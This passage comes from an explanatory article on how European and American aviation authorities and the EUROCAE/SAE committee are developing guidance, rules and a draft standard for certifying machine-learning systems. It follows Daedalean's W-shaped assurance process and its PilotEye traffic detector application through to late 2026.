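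The proposed issue also extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The joint reports deal with supervised learning, where every training example has a correct answer, and their statistical bounds do not carry over easily. A runway detector does not influence the next image in a test set, but a program that steers an aircraft partly determines what it will meet next, so its successive decisions are not independent samples. Engineers could treat each complete simulated flight as one sample, but the result would then depend on how closely the simulator matches real flight.

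EASA's other addition was symbolic AI, which draws conclusions from explicit rules and stored knowledge. In 2023, EASA had observed that some applicants were returning to such systems because of high safety standards, sometimes combining them with neural networks. Much of the W-shaped process does not fit symbolic systems, because a set of rules has no training images to check, so the agency expected to have to generalise it. Daedalean's traffic detector similarly pairs a neural network with conventional software.

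Comments on Issue 03 closed on 12 August 2026. In September EASA still referred to it as a proposal.

### From guidance to proposed rules

EASA can apply the non-binding concept papers to a particular project through a special condition, and was doing so by 2023. A general rule requires formal rulemaking, which the agency began with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025.

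The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024. The Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, covering data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security. It applies to aviation indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's basic aviation law so that these requirements are taken into account in aviation rules. EASA then has to adapt them to aircraft certification.

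According to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), EASA's proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to Level 1 and Level 2 systems that learn from labeled or unlabeled data. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* adds that EASA intends to extend the framework later to reinforcement learning, knowledge-based systems and generative AI.

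The ideas of the joint reports reach this proposal through the concept paper. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's plan for the rulemaking task, states that the work will build on Issue 02 of that paper, whose chapter on learning assurance grew out of the W. In September 2026 EASA was still advising other authorities to ask applicants the reports' central questions: whether their data are representative and how they have verified that the model generalises.

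These demands no longer come only from the joint reports. The AI Act also requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative, so EASA would now have to address representativeness even if it had never worked with Daedalean. The reports' more distinctive contribution is the sequence of steps a developer can follow to produce the evidence.

The three-month comment period ended in February 2026. EASA planned a second proposal for later that year, which would write the general framework into the regulations for each field of aviation, but its September paper does not mention it. As of December 2026, there is no known announcement that EASA has adopted the first proposal or published the second. EASA intends to take much of the technical detail from industry standards, including the one EUROCAE and SAE are drafting.

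## The EUROCAE and SAE standard and the attempt to certify a product

The standard that EASA hopes to draw on comes from a joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and SAE International, an American one. EUROCAE calls its half Working Group 114 and SAE calls its half G-34, so the committee is usually called WG-114/G-34. It dates from 2019, when Daedalean began its first project with EASA. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with the FAA, the committee's contributors come from industry, universities and the authorities. Airbus and Thales each supplied a EUROCAE co-chair in 2021, when Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai presented the project to AI researchers in *EUROCAE WG114*, and both companies still did in October 2026.

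### What a standard adds to EASA's guidance

EASA's concept papers set objectives but often leave open how an applicant can meet them, and they do not bind the FAA. A manufacturer that sells on both sides of the Atlantic wants one method that both authorities accept. Conventional software already has one in DO-178C, which an international committee wrote. The FAA recognised it in an advisory circular, and EASA recognised it in its own acceptable means of compliance. A new standard has no official standing until the authorities recognise it too.

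*Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a 2025 conference paper by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, lists EASA's conditions for recognising the EUROCAE and SAE standard. The standard must serve both aircraft and air traffic systems and cover machine-learning components from end to end. It must also reflect the practices of a wide range of companies, with experience from several use cases and from real certification projects. The W-shaped process came partly from one company's products, so it could not meet that last condition by itself.

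### From a list of problems to a draft

The committee's first publication, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is a statement of concerns that assesses whether existing standards for systems, software and electronics suit machine learning. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, the standards do not, because data partly replace written requirements and conventional equipment has to work with results that are only statistically reliable. EASA and Daedalean were studying much the same problems at the time. The committee's other publication, a 25-page taxonomy from December 2024, classifies AI techniques and gives no guidance.

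The committee's main work is the draft standard, which EUROCAE numbers ED-324 and SAE numbers ARP6983. Its publication date has moved several times. In *Toward a Regulatory Framework to Certify Artificial Intelligence Applications in Aviation* (2023), Monzon Diaz expected the first issue in 2024. EUROCAE later gave the end of 2025 as its target. SAE's first ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened a 45-day public comment period that August. The committee then aimed for June 2026, after a second SAE ballot in March, but missed that date too. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December. As of early December, neither body is known to have published it.

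The title has also become more modest. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) called the document a "process standard" for the "certification approval" of products that use AI. The current title refers only to "development and assurance considerations" for systems that use machine learning.

### The draft beside the W-shaped process

The draft centres on the "machine learning constituent", a term EASA also uses. A constituent is one or more trained models plus the data processing they need to run, and engineers assure it as a single unit. In Daedalean's traffic detector, the constituent would probably include the network and the code that cuts each picture into tiles, while the tracker could stay outside it as conventional software.

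Monzon Diaz, who works at Airbus, goes through the development lifecycle in order. Engineers first describe the conditions in which the constituent has to work, then write its requirements. They prepare the training, validation and test data, and design and train the model. They check that the requirements are correct and complete, and that the data and the model satisfy them. They then implement the constituent under the existing standards for software and electronics, and integrate it into the aircraft's systems. The steps correspond roughly as follows:

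| W-shaped process | Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements management | Operational design domain; constituent requirements; validation | The draft separates the description of operating conditions and the check on the requirements |
| Data management | Data management | The draft also passes a description of the data processing to the software and hardware teams |
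| Learning process management; model training | Model design | The draft combines planning and training |
| Learning process verification; data verification | Verification of data and model | The W puts the independent data review near the end, the draft before implementation |
| Model implementation | Implementation under DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254 | The draft hands this step to existing standards |
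| Inference model verification; requirements verification | Integration of the model, then of the constituent | Similar purpose |

The draft uses "validation" in the usual aviation sense of checking that the requirements are the right ones. This can mislead readers who also read machine-learning work, where the word means comparing candidate models.

Both processes also require engineers to check that the model still performs properly on the flight hardware. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that the trained model may be spread over several pieces of software or hardware, so engineers cannot check it one piece at a time. They have to put the pieces together and then compare the implemented model with the trained one.

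In *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*, Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) calculated how many of the committee's learning-assurance objectives each existing standard or guideline covered. Only three covered more than half. Because the comparison used the committee's own list, a low score means that a document had other aims, not necessarily that it was poor, but the result suggests that the committee could not simply adopt an existing standard.

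### The limits of the first issue

The first issue will cover only supervised learning with models that stay fixed in service, as the joint reports did. It stops at assurance level C, so developers cannot use it if the safety assessment calls for level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes the authorities, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B, and that EASA will not at first accept machine learning at those levels.

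This limit seriously affects van Dijk's plans. On the scale for large aeroplanes, a failure of the traffic detector is hazardous with a pilot on board, which calls for level B, and catastrophic without one, which calls for level A. The rules are milder for small aircraft, so a pilot aid can still qualify at level C, but the pilotless air taxis that van Dijk had in mind are well outside the standard's first issue. Daedalean's article *Behind the Scenes* is more optimistic, arguing that moving from level C to level A takes extra verification but leaves the implementation steps unchanged. The committee evidently has not found that verification easy to define.

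EUROCAE plans separate reports on human factors and information security by the end of 2026. By June 2027, it also plans to produce a set of use cases, supporting information for the standard and an analysis of reinforcement learning. Its list does not include ethics, which takes up a large part of EASA's guidance.

### Van Dijk, Daedalean and the committee

No public document lists van Dijk as a member of WG-114/G-34 or as an author of its work. Nobody from Daedalean is on EUROCAE's list of the committee's leaders, and van Dijk is not among the eleven authors of the paper by Kaakai and colleagues. He could still have been a member, since the committee credits "many individuals (too many to name)" in its slides. He or his engineers may also have attended meetings or sent comments.

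The documented connection is through EASA. Guillaume Soudain, who co-wrote the second joint report and leads EASA's AI programme, represents the agency on the committee, according to *Panel* (Torens and Nagarajan, 2025). EASA credited the first joint report, when it appeared, with developing the W-shaped cycle. Monzon Diaz writes that the draft's lifecycle "is based on the W-shaped process framework proposed by EASA". He thanks Christophe Gabreau, a recent co-chair of the committee, for reviewing the paper, so a plain mistake on this point is less likely.

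Later accounts give weaker evidence for the link. Bezzecchi and colleagues call the draft's lifecycle only "similar" to EASA's model. They name three other works the committee considered: the DEEL white paper, guidance from the University of York on autonomous systems, and an American standard for self-driving vehicles. Neither their paper nor Monzon Diaz's cites the joint reports. The committee started work in 2019, before the first of those reports came out, so its members had time to reach many of the same ideas independently. The sources support the claim that the joint reports shaped the draft's lifecycle through EASA, but not that van Dijk shaped it personally.

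### The landing study with the FAA

Daedalean tried more directly to bring the W-shaped process to the United States. Its study with the FAA, which the FAA posted on its website in May 2022, aimed to find out whether the landing system could help pilots of small private aircraft and whether the W-shaped process could meet the intent of the FAA's certification rules. Van Dijk was one of its sixteen authors.

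The flight tests took place in Florida in March 2021, with FAA researchers on board a Cessna 182 provided by the American avionics company Avidyne. The summary lists two flights and eighteen approaches, but the appendix plots twenty approaches, eleven from one flight and nine from the other. The pilots flew ordinary approaches and harder ones, with poor light, steep descents and sharp rolls. Future Transport News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, which reprints an article by Daedalean, quotes van Dijk as saying that the system picked out one runway from almost 5 km away, even though that runway was not in its training images.

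Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. The flights could show that it worked in the air, but there were far too few to establish a failure rate. Even eighteen perfect approaches would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a system that fails on about 15 percent of approaches.

The study matched each step of the W-shaped process to the objectives of DO-178C and concluded that, within the project's limited scope, the process supplied "all the elements for a complete safety assessment". This was Daedalean's assessment of a process it had helped to invent. A notice at the front of the report states that the findings are the authors' own and not FAA policy, and the FAA has not published its own assessment.

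### Where the FAA and EASA differ

EASA and the FAA both start with models that stay fixed in service, and neither accepts a lower standard of evidence for a network just because it is a small part of a larger system. But EASA wrote general guidance first and is applying it to products as they arrive, while the FAA prefers to learn from individual products and generalise later. The FAA settles new questions in an issue paper, a document in which it and an applicant agree on how one project will show compliance.

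Collins Aerospace went through this process with a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose this function because it carried little risk. It needed only level D, and the pilot could ignore the advice. The company described the network, its training data and its test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can satisfy the rules.

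The authorities also disagree about what the evidence should cover. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft standard puts too much weight on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the model, such as its expected error, the confidence in that figure and how far a small change in the input alters the output, and then to show that the installed system meets them. EASA's main worry is that the standard will come too late for its rulemaking, but this has become less pressing because its rulemaking is late too. In September 2026, EASA still had to respond to the comments on its first proposal (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*).

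The joint reports include both a W-shaped process for controlling development, which suits EASA and the committee, and a statistical bound from test images. The bound concerns the finished network, so it is much closer to what the FAA is asking for.

The disagreement could force an applicant to prepare two sets of evidence for the same product. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the cost might keep machine learning out of aircraft. They have an interest in giving this warning because their employers would have to pay, but a small company like Daedalean would find the cost harder to afford. Bezzecchi and colleagues recommend that the authorities run joint pilot projects and accept each other's findings under the existing EU–US safety agreement. Meanwhile, they advise companies to prepare for whichever demand is stricter.

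### The application for PilotEye

Daedalean's traffic detector became an early test of such cooperation. In December 2021 Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft model, and asked EASA to validate the work at the same time. The product, PilotEye, was designed to warn pilots of small aeroplanes about other aircraft, drones and birds. Avidyne supervised the application and most of the hardware. Daedalean was responsible for the network, the software around it and the programmable chip that runs it. It used the W-shaped process for the machine-learning part.

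In April 2022 the FAA issued an issue paper for the project, and EASA issued its equivalent, a certification review item. Neither text is public. That year EASA also published a special condition for machine learning in small aeroplanes, in which it told applicants to use the first issue of its concept paper.

The expected approval date was repeatedly pushed back. AIN's *Avidyne Moving Ahead with AI Avionics* (2022) reported that Avidyne expected approval in 2023. Warwick's *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* later gave early 2025. By June 2025 the authorities had completed two of four audits, and AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight* (2025) reported that Daedalean expected to certify PilotEye and a helicopter version at level C by the end of the year. Gouverneur gave the same target when Scerri interviewed him at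 that year's Paris Airshow. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, written after Destinus had announced its purchase of the company, still listed two audits as passed and gave summer 2025 as the start of the third.

As of December 2026, neither the companies nor the authorities are known to have announced an approval, refusal or withdrawal. Avidyne's current role is also unclear. In May 2025, AIN (2025) described Moog as Daedalean's only publicly acknowledged partner among avionics makers.

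Nobody has publicly explained the delay. The sale to Destinus, which is interested in weapons, may have slowed the civil work, but it cannot explain the targets Daedalean missed before August 2025. The authorities may have wanted more evidence about the network, or there may have been problems with the hardware, the conventional software or funding. Gouverneur told AOPA that nobody had begun testing the new concepts in practice before this project, so some delay was likely even if the method was sound.

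The two completed audits are modest evidence for the method. In an ordinary software project, the first two audits cover the plans and the development work, and the third covers verification. If PilotEye followed that pattern, the authorities had accepted enough of Daedalean's approach to continue. They would not yet have finished judging the hardest requirements in the joint reports, which are that the test data represent real flying and that the measured error is low enough.

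Approval would also have covered only a modest use, because PilotEye supplements the pilot's lookout and existing traffic-warning equipment and does not steer the aircraft. Daedalean had planned to reach level B in 2024 with a landing system that could take control of the aircraft in an emergency. There is no public sign that it has applied for approval of that system.
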